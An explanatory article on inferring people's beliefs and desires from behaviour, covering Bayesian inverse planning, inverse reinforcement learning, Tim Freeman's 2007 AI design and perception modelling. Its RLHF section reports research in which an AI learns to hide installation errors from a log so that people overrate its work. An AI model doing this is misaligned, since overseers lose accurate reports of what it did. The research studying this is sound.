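# Inferring a Person's Beliefs and Desires from Their Actions and Perceptions

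## What goes into the inference and what comes out

People constantly infer what someone believed and wanted by working backwards from what that person saw and did. When a man opens a door, looks inside, closes it and turns round, anyone watching supposes that he was looking for something and did not find it.

Several fields have tried to turn this kind of guess into a calculation. Cognitive scientists want to explain how people infer one another's beliefs and desires, while economists want to predict what people will do when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and so has little data on how buyers behave under a lower one. Researchers estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the high tax, then calculated what owners with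 the same preferences would do under other rates. AI researchers usually aim to build a machine that acts on people's values, and the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) observes that they mostly try to infer those values from behaviour. Freeman (2007), in *UCaRtMaAI paper*, sketched an AI that would construct its own goals from the utilities it inferred for people.

### The record and the result

The input is a chronological record of a person's perceptions and voluntary actions. A perception is the information that reached the person, which may differ from what was there to be seen. For example, a person doesn't perceive a "closed" sign if a parked van hides it from them. A voluntary action is something the person did by choice, such as walking into a shop, rather than by accident, such as tripping over its doorstep.

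The inference outputs a probability distribution and a utility function. The probability distribution represents the person's beliefs about the state of the world, such as whether or not it is raining. The utility function represents the person's desires by giving a number to each outcome. Nothing else is needed if beliefs and desires together completely determine what someone chooses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes as the standard view, though one open to dispute.

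This kind of inference involves both the person's probabilities about the world ("it will probably rain") and the observer's probabilities about the person ("she probably thinks it will rain"), which are easy to confuse. The inference usually produces many candidate pairs of a belief and a utility function, with a probability for each pair.

### Expected utility and policies

The link from beliefs and desires to action is expected utility. To find the expected utility of an action a, take each outcome o that might follow, multiply its utility by the probability the person gives it if they do a, and add up the results:

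EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

A utility maximiser always picks the action with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk. Suppose the walker puts the chance of rain at 0.6, and assigns a utility of 5 to staying dry while carrying the umbrella, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to staying dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 · 0 + 0.4 · 10 = 4, so a maximiser takes it.

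If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of preference is the same as before, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the maximiser leaves it at home. An observer therefore needs to learn the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes which action has the highest expected utility. So the observer can fix two of the utilities by convention and infer only the rest.

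A policy is a rule that gives the person's action, or the probability of each action, for every situation or history of perceptions. With the first set of utilities, the walker's policy is to take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one half. The planner is the process that turns desires and beliefs into a policy. A maximiser's planner is perfectly rational, but a real person's may not be.

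### Softmax choice

Nobody picks the best option every time. Most work in this area allows for that with softmax choice, in which better actions are more probable but no action is impossible:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · EU(a))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the probabilities come from computing the right-hand side for every available action and scaling the results to add up to 1. The parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses the best action. In the first umbrella case, the two expected utilities are 5 and 4. The walker takes the umbrella half the time when β = 0, about 73% of the time when β = 1, and about 95% of the time when β = 3. As β grows further, the walker comes closer to always choosing the action with the higher expected utility.

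There are two quite different stories about where the randomness comes from. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, treat it as imperfect planning: people tend towards the best action and sometimes miss. The econometric models that Rawat and Rust survey have a person who always takes the best action, but for reasons that include something the researcher cannot see, such as a passing mood. Given a particular assumption about how those hidden reasons vary, the same formula comes out. (Economists usually write the noise as σ, which is 1/β here, and keep the letter β for the rate at which people discount the future.)

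Either way, the formula can account only for unsystematic deviations from the best action, as noted in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which uses it to infer goals. It can explain a walker who occasionally forgets the umbrella, but not one who underestimates the chance of rain every time.

### Priors and Bayes' rule

Softmax choice runs forwards, from beliefs and desires to behaviour. Bayes' rule turns it round:

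P(explanation | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | explanation) · P(explanation)

The last term is the prior, the probability the observer gives to an explanation before seeing the data. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a neighbour expects rain, then sees her leave home with an umbrella. She takes it 90% of the time when she expects rain and 10% of the time when she doesn't. The two products are 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the probability that she expects rain rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%.

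Baker and colleagues call the general method inverse planning, by analogy with the idea that vision is computer graphics run in reverse. In one of their experiments, sixteen people watched animations of a mouse running through a box to a piece of cheese. In one condition, the mouse always ran first to an unmarked spot in the middle, wherever it started. The first run fitted both "it wants the cheese" and "it wants the cheese by way of that spot", and observers expected a direct route next time. With each further detour, they grew more confident that the mouse would make another. Bayes' rule produces this pattern when the simple goal has the higher prior and the complicated goal makes the later runs more probable.

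### Choosing while part of the world is out of sight

The umbrella is a single choice. Much of life is a string of choices in which people move about, look at things and change their minds, and the usual model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It is a model of repeated choice by an agent that sees only part of the state of the world. Someone hunting for lost keys will do as an instance:

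- The **state** is where the keys are and where the person is standing.
- An **action** is a step, or opening a drawer.
- The **transition rule** gives the probability of each next state after an action: walk to the hall, and you are in the hall.
- An **observation** is what the person then sees, which depends on the state but need not reveal all of it.
- The **belief update** is Bayes' rule again, this time inside the person's head.

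The last part of the model is a utility function, which here is often a reward for each step. Finding the keys gives a positive reward, and each minute of searching gives a small negative one.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, write the belief update for a world that stays put while the person looks around. The new probability of a state s is proportional to the old probability times the chance of making the observation o if s were the case:

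new b(s) ∝ P(o | s) · old b(s)

Suppose the searcher thinks her keys are in the coat with probability 0.6, the drawer with probability 0.3 and the car with probability 0.1. She searches the coat and doesn't find them. If she never overlooks keys, the probability for the coat drops to 0, while the drawer rises to 0.75 and the car to 0.25. If she overlooks them one time in ten when they are there, the probability for the coat is still about 0.13, and it may be rational for her to check it again later. An observer who ignored the chance that she overlooked them would find the second search baffling. For the same reason, the input to the inference has to be what the person perceived rather than what was in front of them.

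### Why beliefs and desires come together

Suppose the walker leaves the umbrella at home. She may have the first set of utilities and think the chance of rain is only 0.4, so that leaving it is worth 6 and taking it is worth 5. Or she may have the second set, with its milder dislike of getting wet, and think the chance is 0.6. Because both explanations fit the same action, an observer must already know either her beliefs or her desires to infer the other.

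Baker and colleagues give the example of Harold, a student who crosses campus on a Sunday to a library that turns out to be locked. The most natural explanation is that he wanted a book and falsely believed the library was open. But he may have been almost sure it was closed and so desperate for the book that a slim chance was worth the walk. Or, if he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may have known the library was closed and come to use the drop box. The walk is consistent with all three explanations, so the observer has to rely on context and on priors about what students tend to want and know.

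Economists met the same difficulty in survey and market data. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, wrote that observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, and that researchers commonly deal with this by assuming what people expect. He thought they should instead ask people what they expect and record the answers as probabilities. Reynaert, Xu and Zhao (2025), in *Estimating Choice Models with Unobserved Expectations over Attributes*, developed methods that estimate preferences without strong assumptions about how people form expectations.

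Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed people animations of a student looking for lunch among food trucks, some of them hidden behind a building. In one, he walks past the Korean truck, sees the Lebanese truck around the corner, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers concluded that he most wanted the Mexican truck and had expected to find it around the corner, though it was nowhere in the scene. Across 73 such scenes, a model that inferred beliefs and desires jointly had a correlation of 0.91 with viewers' ratings of what the student wanted and 0.78 with their ratings of what he had believed. For a model in which the student always knows where the trucks are, the correlations were 0.72 and roughly zero, so leaving out false beliefs worsened the match for desires as well. These correlations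 measure only agreement with human viewers, since the student was a triangle on a screen and had no real desires to compare against.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

A closely related task in machine learning does not require inferring beliefs. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. This reverses reinforcement learning, which starts with a known reward and finds good behaviour. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir put the problem in the Bayesian form used above and infer a probability distribution over reward functions. They still take the dynamics of the system as given, which remains the usual set-up. For example, *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) assumes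 access to the transition rule and treats only the reward as unknown.

This simplification is sensible for many purposes. Rawat and Rust describe an application to Google Maps that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. The simplification is reasonable there because drivers often have a fair idea of where their routes go.

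The plain version can't represent a person's mistaken beliefs because it uses one description of the world both as the truth and as what the person believes. If that description includes the locked library, the model can explain Harold's walk only as noise or as the result of a reward for walking to a locked door.

### The café example

Maya is choosing between two cafés. Café B is always open, but Café A may be closed, and she cannot tell until she gets there. By convention, going to B is worth 1 to her and arriving at a closed café is worth 0. Going to A when it is open is worth u. She believes A is open with probability p.

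| | A is open (probability p) | A is closed (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Go to A | u | 0 |
| Go to B | 1 | 1 |

The expected utility of going to A is p · u + (1 − p) · 0 = p · u, and the expected utility of going to B is 1. If Maya maximises expected utility, she goes to A when p · u exceeds 1. If she follows softmax choice, she goes to A with probability exp(β · p · u) / (exp(β · p · u) + exp(β)), which is one half when p · u equals 1 and increases with p · u.

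This simplified example assumes that walking takes no time or effort, that Maya cannot go on to B after finding A closed, and that B is worth the same to her whether or not A is open. An observer sees where she goes and has an estimate of what she saw beforehand. The unknowns are her belief, p, and her desire, u.

The work of finding them goes in this order:

1. Estimate the data: which of the person's movements were voluntary, and what information reached them.
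2. Extend the record to situations in which nobody has observed the person.
3. Search for beliefs and desires that would make a utility maximiser behave the same way.
4. Test the ambiguities and the assumptions, including the assumption that the person maximises utility at all.
5. Check the result against evidence that the search did not use.

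## Freeman's 2007 algorithm

In 2007, Tim Freeman designed an AI that would watch people, infer what they believed and wanted, and try to give them what they wanted. He described it in a paper, *Using Compassion and Respect to Motivate an Artificial Intelligence*, and wrote some accompanying code. Unlike standard inverse reinforcement learning, his algorithm infers people's beliefs as well as their desires. The account below is based on Freeman's posts about the algorithm on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI, rather than on the paper itself.

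### Explaining everyone at once

The AI observes people's behavior and generates many possible explanations for it. Each explanation includes a mind-state, which is the condition of a person's mind at a given moment, and Mind-Physics, which is how that condition changes. It also includes Beliefs, a function that takes the mind-state as input and outputs, among other things, what the person expects to happen. Finally, the explanation needs a utility function for the person.

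Suppose Maya walks past Café A one evening, sees the chairs stacked on the tables, and goes to Café B the next morning. Perhaps she likes A more, but she remembered the chairs, concluded that A had probably closed down, and didn't want to risk a wasted trip. Or perhaps she forgot the chairs overnight and prefers B. An algorithm that inferred her beliefs directly from the record of her perceptions couldn't consider the second explanation. Freeman's algorithm can, because it derives her beliefs from an inferred mind-state, which may have lost the memory.

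The AI gives a probability to each complete explanation, so it doesn't have to work out Maya's beliefs before her desires or the other way round. When two explanations fit her behaviour equally well, the prior determines which is more probable.

The algorithm also produces one joint explanation of everyone it has observed, so a program has to describe what people have in common only once. If a description of how human minds generally work takes 10,000 bits of code and the details of each person take another 500, separate explanations of 100 people would need 1,050,000 bits, while a joint explanation would need 60,000. A joint explanation also lets the AI use evidence about some people to make inferences about others. If nearly everyone who asks for an apple goes on to eat it, the AI can guess that a stranger who asks for one is hungry.

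### The speed prior

Freeman's prior is the speed prior, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2002. It treats each explanation as a computer program and favours programs that are short and run quickly. A simple version is:

P(program) ∝ 2^(−length) / time

Length is measured in bits and time in computing steps. Each extra bit halves the prior, and so does each doubling of the running time. A program that is two bits longer than another but runs ten times faster therefore has 10/4 = 2.5 times the prior.

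The penalty for length favours rules over lists. If Maya goes to Café A every day except Sunday, she may prefer A and believe that it closes on Sundays. Let a program for that explanation take 40 bits. She may instead have a fresh whim every morning, which takes one bit per morning to record. Both explanations reproduce her choices exactly. But after 60 mornings, the list of whims is 20 bits longer than the rule, which makes the rule about a million times more probable if the two programs are equally fast. Freeman expected the simplest explanations to dominate in this way. (Researchers later proved that simplicity does not single out the right desires once the person may be irrational.)

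The penalty for time makes the prior possible to compute. Some short programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them, so a computer could never finish computing a prior based on length alone. With the speed prior, the computer can drop a program that has already run too long to have much weight in the prior. The full algorithm is still too slow to be practical, because the number of possible programs doubles with every extra bit of length.

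### A request for an apple

Wei Dai, a computer engineer on the mailing list, saw two problems. The first arises when a man says to the AI, "Please get an apple for me." To work out what he wants, the AI has to know what he expects to happen when he says it, which depends on what he thinks the AI will do. But what the AI will do depends on what it thinks he expects, so the reasoning seems circular.

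Freeman replied that the algorithm isn't fully circular, because the AI doesn't need to predict its own action first. It treats the man's expectation as one more unknown, and the Beliefs part of each explanation supplies a value for it. Any further reflection, such as the man's thoughts about what the AI thinks he expects, happens inside Beliefs or perhaps inside Mind-Physics. This reflection has to stop at some point because the prior favours simple explanations.

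For example, the man may want a snack and expect the AI to take an apple from the bowl in the kitchen. Or he may want the freshest apple he can get and expect the AI to drive to an orchard. If he has asked for fruit before and happily eaten what came from the bowl, the first explanation needs less code to fit his past behaviour. The AI can still consider that he is thinking about what it thinks, but each layer of reflection makes the program longer. A layer that takes 10 bits cuts the prior by a factor of about a thousand, so it would have to make his behaviour about a thousand times more probable to compensate.

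This answers Dai's worry that the calculation would never end, but an explanation can be simple and still be wrong about what the man wants. Freeman did not say which apple the AI would fetch. The answer would depend on how the man and everyone else had behaved, which Dai hadn't specified, and Freeman added that he didn't "have enough brainpower to run the AI's algorithm".

The reply has another advantage that Freeman didn't mention. The man's expectation about the AI can be false, as Harold's belief about the library was. He may expect an apple from the bowl when the AI was about to order a crate of apples. The algorithm keeps what he expects separate from what the AI would really do, so it can learn from the request that he wants one apple.

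### Utilities as whole numbers

Dai's second problem was that a person's behaviour doesn't determine the zero point or unit of their utilities. This doesn't matter for predicting one person, but Freeman's AI has to weigh people's desires against one another. Doubling all of Maya's utilities would double her influence over the AI, and none of her choices could show whether the doubling was right.

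Freeman answered that utilities in his algorithm are whole numbers with a fixed number of bits. With ten bits, they run from 0 to 1023. Multiplying them by a large number pushes some past the maximum, which breaks the explanation, so it contributes nothing to the result. In his code, the parameter "utility_bits" sets the size of the range, and the check "check_reasonable_utilities" uses it.

The limit rules out some scales but leaves many possible. If Maya's utilities are 0 for finding Café A closed, 50 for Café B and 100 for Café A when it is open, she goes to A whenever she thinks the chance that it is open is above one half. Multiplying these utilities by 11 would put the top value, 1100, out of range, but multiplying them by 10 gives 0, 500 and 1000, which fit and lead to the same choices. The same is true of any three evenly spaced whole numbers in the range, such as 0, 1 and 2, and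 there are 261,632 such sets.

Maya's behaviour doesn't distinguish between them, so the choice depends on the prior, and the speed prior doesn't measure how strongly she feels. It would probably favour 0, 1 and 2, because small numbers generally take fewer bits to write down. Another person, Tom, goes to A whenever he thinks the chance that it is open is above 0.37. The smallest whole numbers that fit his behaviour are 0, 37 and 100. If the AI used the smallest numbers for both people, Tom's favourite outcome would count for 100 and Maya's for 2, although nothing suggests that he cares 50 times as much as she does.

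Ten bits are also too few to describe ordinary caution. Suppose someone has a utility of 0 for being dead, 1022 for being alive without an apple and 1023 for being alive with one. This makes death as bad as the range allows, relative to the preference for having the apple. Yet to get the apple, this person would cross a road with a 1 in 1,100 chance of being killed. Freeman offered 1023 only as an example, and a larger range would help. With 30 bits, utilities run to about a billion, which is enough to describe caution about crossing roads but leaves far more room for rescaling.

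### Comparing one person with another

Economists call the underlying problem the interpersonal comparison of utilities. One way to set a common scale would be to assign 0 to each person's worst possible outcome and 1023 to their best. Apart from rounding, this would leave only one version of each person's utility function. It would also be a moral choice, because someone with mild feelings about everything would have as much influence as someone with intense feelings.

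Freeman thought the arithmetic was straightforward once every utility had the same maximum, since the AI could take a weighted average. He defended comparing different people's desires by saying everyone would agree that his desire to stay alive tomorrow is greater than Dai's probable desire to eat dinner tomorrow. He argued that because people routinely make such comparisons, there must be an algorithm for them, given the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer can carry out any step-by-step calculation.

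The argument works only if human judgement is itself a calculation of this kind. Even then, it shows only that some algorithm would reproduce people's comparisons, and a common maximum might not be that algorithm. People who compare a death with a missed dinner draw on their own knowledge of hunger and fear and on what others choose. They also disagree about harder cases, so an algorithm that copied them would have to copy someone in particular. Freeman asked the list for better ideas. He was surely right that an AI serving many people can't avoid the problem, because it will often have to choose between helping one person and helping another.

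### Compassion and respect

*Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility* (Freeman, 2007) explains how the AI would use the utilities it had inferred. It multiplies each gain to a person by a compassion coefficient and each loss by a respect coefficient, and adds the results. If the two coefficients are equal, the AI behaves like Robin Hood, taking money or even an internal organ from one person whenever someone else needs it slightly more. If respect is far higher than compassion, it tends to do nothing, because almost every action harms somebody a little. Freeman guessed that respect should be about ten times compassion. Taking something worth 5 units to Tom and giving it to Maya, who gains 30, would then count as 30 − 50 = −20, so the AI would leave it with Tom. He wanted the ratio to be as high as possible while still leaving the AI motivated to prevent most violent crime.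 If an attack would cost the victim 200 units and give the attacker 10, the AI would step in only if the ratio were below 20. He suggested setting the ratio by showing the AI videos of violent crime and comparing its estimates for victims and perpetrators. But those estimates depend on the scale used for each person's utilities, so doubling the victim's would raise the limit from 20 to 40.

The AI also has to decide how much to value future outcomes. Joshua Fox, another member of the list, suggested exponential discounting, which reduces the value of an outcome by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. Freeman imagined an AI that discounts at 10% a year in an economy that grows at 20%, where the dollar cost of a unit of utility stays the same. By waiting a year, the AI could buy 1.2 times as much utility, and each unit would count for about 0.9 as much, so waiting would be worth about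 1.08 times as much as acting now. The AI would keep waiting until growth slowed, and people would get nothing in the meantime. Freeman also didn't know how to limit the AI's search unless he gave it a finite time horizon. He thought the AI might eventually infer how to discount time along with people's utilities.

### Objections to the paper

Freeman admitted that the paper needed revision and that nobody had yet understood it without a personal explanation from him. Peter (2007), an investor who blogs as Bayesian Investor, wrote in *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect* that the design came close to what people would need if they had unlimited computing power. But he found no clear explanation of how the AI would infer utility functions from behaviour, though he said the source code, which he hadn't read, might contain one. This gap is serious because everything the AI does for people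 depends on that step. Besides a prior, the algorithm needs a rule for how well an explanation fits what a person did, including when the person slipped or chose badly.

Peter also objected that Freeman adjusted the design to produce results that matched his intuitions. One of Freeman's concerns was whether an AI sent to buy apples would pay the grocer. Peter thought the AI should be able to work this out from people's utilities and how property rights affect them. If it found something better than property rights, he thought people should accept it, provided they had good ways of checking that the AI was serving them. The same objection applies to the respect ratio of about 10, which Freeman chose to avoid outcomes he disliked. But some choice of this kind is unavoidable, because giving gains and losses equal weight would also be a rule that nobody had inferred from behaviour.

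They also disagreed about Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in Heaven should outweigh every earthly concern. Freeman worried that the AI would become hard to predict if a decision about apples involved Heaven and Hell. His limit on utilities partly solves this problem. With a maximum of 1023, a one in a million chance of Heaven adds at most about 0.001 to an expected utility, too little to outweigh even a one-unit difference between two certain outcomes. But for someone who puts the chance at 10%, the prospect of Heaven could still outweigh everything else.

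Peter was less worried, because people reason badly about tiny probabilities and the AI might well be right where they were wrong. That may be true when the AI makes its own decisions. But when it infers what people want, their bad reasoning is part of the data, and an algorithm that assumes they maximise utility will mistake some of their errors for desires.

Freeman's paper came up again years later on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*. A commenter was looking for a learning algorithm that would assume its data was produced by something pursuing a goal, and then infer that goal. He wanted to avoid an AI that learns to value its own reward button. The button always goes down when people approve of something, but it has no goal, so such an algorithm should instead infer the goal of the person pressing it.

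When someone pointed him to Freeman's paper, he agreed that the idea was very similar but called "human", "behavior", "perception" and "belief" ad hoc notions. He wanted a more mathematical approach, with uncertainty about the utility function, and preferred to model human minds directly. Freeman's algorithm already includes this uncertainty, since it assigns probabilities to many explanations. His objection to the ad hoc notions is stronger, because before the algorithm can explain anyone's behaviour, someone has to specify which objects in the world are people, which of their movements count as behaviour and what information reached them.

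Doing without those notions creates a different problem, raised in another comment in the thread. An algorithm that looks for goal-seeking of any kind might find the goals of a process that acts on people instead of the people's own goals. For instance, it could infer an advertiser's desires from a shopper's response to an advertising campaign. Even a rough definition of "human" would at least specify whose desires to look for.

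## Estimate which actions were voluntary and what the person perceived

A camera outside Café A records moving shapes. To infer what Maya believed and wanted, someone must first use the footage to list what she did voluntarily and what she perceived. Mistakes in this list are serious because the later steps rely on it being correct and involve looking for a belief or desire behind every entry.

### Dividing movement into acts

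A minute of footage can be counted as one act ("Maya went to Café A") or as dozens of separate steps, and the way it is counted affects how strong the evidence looks. Suppose Maya is twice as likely to step towards A if she prefers A as she is if she prefers B. If she chose afresh at every step, ten steps towards A would favour the explanation that she prefers A by 1,024 to 1. If she decided at home and then just walked, they would favour it by only 2 to 1. The truth is usually somewhere in between, since she could have turned back but probably wasn't reconsidering at every step.

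A common shortcut is to divide the record into fixed intervals, such as an hour for hospital data or a few frames for video. This is easy to automate, but an interval may contain two decisions or none.

### A test for voluntary action

One test of whether a movement was voluntary is whether the person would have moved differently if they had believed or wanted something else. Maya's walk to Café A was voluntary by this test, because she would not have gone there if she had wanted to be at B. Blinking at a puff of air would not count as voluntary, since she would have blinked whatever she wanted.

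Some actions are only partly voluntary. If a person aims for the tea button on a vending machine but hits the coffee button, she chose to press a button but did not choose coffee. If she pulls at a locked door, she chose to try to open it but not to fail. In both cases, the observer should record what she was trying to do rather than what happened.

Coercion can work by force or by threat. A woman has no choice when a crowd carries her down the street, but when a robber threatens her and demands her purse, she still chooses between two bad options. Handing over the purse is therefore voluntary, and the observer can make sense of it only if the record of her perceptions includes the threat.

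| What happened | What to record | What the observer infers from a wrong record |
|---|---|---|
| Maya trips on A's doorstep | She was walking into A | She wanted to fall |
| A car backfires and she flinches away from A | She was heading for A | She dislikes something about A |
| She aims for tea and hits coffee | She tried to get tea | She prefers coffee |
| A crowd carries her past A to B | Nothing about her taste in cafés | She prefers B |
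| She gives a robber her purse | She gave it up under threat | She is generous to strangers |
| She pulls at A's locked door and leaves | She tried to get in | She didn't want coffee after all |
| She sees her boss inside A and turns away | She chose to turn away | Nothing, if the observer dismisses it as a flinch |

If we model Maya as a strict utility maximiser, recording a single fall as a choice implies that falling was her best option. Assuming softmax choice instead reduces this error but doesn't remove it. With β = 1, someone who falls on one entry in 200 appears to value staying upright 5.3 units more than falling. Someone who falls on one entry in ten because of poor balance appears to value it only 2.2 units more.

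More data doesn't help if the errors all bias the estimate in the same direction. Suppose Maya goes to A on 30 mornings and to B on 10, but on 5 of those 10 the police had closed the road to A. Assume that going to B is worth 1 to her and β = 1. An observer who counts all 40 mornings as choices gets odds of 3 to 1 and infers that going to A is worth 2.1. Without the 5 forced mornings, the odds are 6 to 1 and the inferred value is 2.8.

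### Estimating actions from video

Most video has no action labels, so researchers have trained programs to add them. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes an example from the video game Minecraft. Researchers used a small set of labelled play to train an inverse model, which estimates the action taken between one moment and the next. They then used it to label a far larger set of internet videos, and a system trained on those labels learned to mine diamonds. The survey warns that an inverse model's errors accumulate at the edges of its training data. This especially matters when inferring desires, because unusual behaviour is often the most revealing.

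In *Learning to Act Without Actions*, Schmidt and Jiang (2023) trained an inverse model without any labels. It receives the frames before and after an action and produces a short code. A second network, the forward model, receives only the earlier frame and the code, and predicts the later frame. The code is too small to hold a whole picture, so training pushes the inverse model to encode what changed. In a simple game, the player causes most of the changes.

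In many of the 16 games tested, the codes formed clusters that matched the player's real actions. About 200 labelled examples were then enough to translate the codes into those actions, and the resulting player did better than one trained by trial and error for 4 million steps. But the codes capture an action's visible effects, so if an effect is delayed, the action appears to happen late.

Ordinary video is harder because things other than people, such as leaves, also move. Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, found that their codes described motion at a particular place in the picture. When they applied the code for a man walking left to a video of a flying ball, the ball stopped and moved left. In a video of two people, applying a walking code made only the person nearest the original walker's position start to move.

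In *World Models as Native Latent Action Models*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2026) use a large video model as both the inverse and the forward model. The video model can already generate a plausible continuation of a clip from its first frame alone, so in training it tends not to use the code. To prevent this, they train it on pairs of clips that share a first frame but differ in timing. In the second clip, the motion may pause, speed up or never begin. Because only the code distinguishes the two clips, it has to encode the motion. The code holds 4,096 numbers per clip, compared with about 8.8 million in the video model's own representation.

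The training video came from 46 sources and showed robots, people and simulations. Li and colleagues used recorded actions from only two of those sources. The codes scored higher than those of earlier systems on a benchmark for identifying actions and predicting robot controls. A robot in generated video could repeat a motion taken from human hands. Learning from the codes also raised robots' success rate from 23.3% to 76.7% at stacking three blocks, and from 33.3% to 90.0% at putting shoes in a box.

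The codes don't separate voluntary movements from involuntary ones. A trip on a doorstep gets a code just as a step does, so even with perfect codes, an observer would still have to decide which movements were voluntary. *Reconstructing Is Not Acting* (2026) points out that training a model to reproduce the next frame doesn't specify which changes belong in the code. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) adds that different actions may produce similar outcomes, so inverse models need enough examples with known actions.

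Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026) infer intentions directly from video in *IntentVLM*. One video-language model proposes goals and a second picks the one that best explains the behaviour, reaching up to 80% accuracy on benchmark tests. They acknowledge that people can fail to do what they intend, but assume that the people observed are neither deceptive nor pursuing unattainable goals. That assumption would be false if Harold went to the locked library for a book.

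### What was there, what was in view and what she noticed

Suppose Café A has a "closed" sign on its door. Maya can see the sign if nothing blocks her view, but she may not notice it if she is reading a message on her phone. The sign changes her beliefs only if she notices it.

The simplest approach is to assume she sees everything. Walking to A then looks like noise or a preference for closed cafés. The same problem arose with Harold's walk to the locked library.

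The same assumption causes problems when AI systems learn from people's opinions of their work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of an AI's behaviour, and an algorithm uses their choices to estimate how much they value each outcome. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when people see only part of the behaviour but the algorithm treats them as if they saw all of it.

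In one of their examples, an AI can try to install software, and the person sees only a log. If the installation fails, the AI can hide the error message. Suppose a failure with a visible error is worth −5 to the person, a hidden failure is worth −7, and not trying is worth 0. When the log is empty, the person thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the AI didn't try, so they rate the empty log at 0.2 × (−7) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.4. The algorithm assigns −1.4 to the hidden failure, so hiding an error scores better than showing it, although the person would rather see it.

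Lang and colleagues proved a general version of this for cases where the same events always produce the same view. The algorithm learns how good things look to the person. If the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best, the AI will lead people to overestimate its results more than the best behaviour would (deceptive inflation), sacrifice real value so that people underestimate its results less (overjustification), or both. For example, an AI overjustifies when it fills the log with unwanted detail to prove that it did the job.

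They also gave the algorithm a correct account of what the person believed. It then found the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases (once by luck, in their view), while the standard algorithm never did. In the other case, the AI still hid errors, because people's feedback can't show how they value two outcomes that produce the same log.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea and proposes treating feedback as a judgment of what the person believed had happened. In an early RLHF experiment, people sometimes approved of a simulated robot hand that was only in front of a ball because they thought it was holding the ball. An algorithm that accounted for this belief could interpret their approval as approval of holding the ball.

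People don't form beliefs about every detail of what an AI did, so Lang and Forré model beliefs about a limited set of features. Suppose someone gives 12 points to a clip when she believes the hand is near the ball and holding it, and 2 points when she believes it is only near. Holding the ball is then worth 10. If she had always believed both or neither, her scores would show only the combined value of the two. In general, the feedback determines her values if her beliefs vary enough across clips that the features she believes were present can be combined to match those of anything the AI might really do. Because nobody can write down a person's beliefs exactly, Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to approximate them, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

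### Limiting the evidence to what each person could perceive

An observer can use the positions of people and obstacles to work out what a person could see, rather than assume they saw everything. The same idea applies to hearing. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents PIP-ToM, a system that keeps a separate store of evidence for each character in a story or video. An event enters a character's store only if the character could see or hear it, or did it themselves.

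The stores also record where information came from. If Jessica tells Kevin that a magazine is in the cabinet, his store records that he heard her say so, not that the magazine is there. If he looks in the cabinet and finds nothing, that is evidence against the magazine being there, but if he never opens it, that isn't evidence either way.

To test the stores, Liao and colleagues adapted 50 stories in which a character sees an object in one place before it moves to another. They varied where the object went and whether the character saw it move, then asked the system where the object was and where the character thought it was. All versions of the system used the language model GPT-4o. When the character didn't see the move, PIP-ToM was right about the character's belief 99% of the time, compared with 22% without the stores. All 78 mistakes without the stores gave the object's real location.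 Both versions always answered correctly when asked where the object was, so the errors came from attributing the system's own information to the character.

PIP-ToM also scored 92.6% on MuMA-ToM, a benchmark about household interactions, and 95% on MMToM-QA, which shows people searching for objects. An earlier system, AutoToM, scored 81.4% and 83% with the same language model and information about events. Removing the stores lowered PIP-ToM's accuracy on MMToM-QA's questions about goals from 90.3% to 76.0%, so mistakes about what people could see led to mistakes about what they wanted.

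Liao and colleagues examined 121 cases that the system got right with the stores and wrong without them. In 76, the error suggested that the system had used information the character lacked. The system simply gave the real state of the world in only 22 of these. In another 37, it explained the character's behaviour using events the character didn't know about, an error that is harder to spot.

However, PIP-ToM needs its input to specify who could see or hear each event, and it counts everything in view as seen. It would therefore treat Maya as having read the notice, even though she was looking at her phone.

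### Treating perception as unknown

To allow for inattention, the observer can infer what Maya noticed along with her beliefs and desires, as some Bayesian models of other minds do. Suppose the notice is in plain view and the observer thinks there is an 80% chance that she noticed it. A is worth 2 to her when it is open, and β = 3. If she noticed, she expects nothing from A and goes there only 4.7% of the time. If she didn't, she thinks A is open with probability 0.9 and goes there 91.7% of the time. She goes to A. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she noticed the notice falls to:

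(0.8 × 0.047) / (0.8 × 0.047 + 0.2 × 0.917) ≈ 17%

### When the person saw more than the record shows

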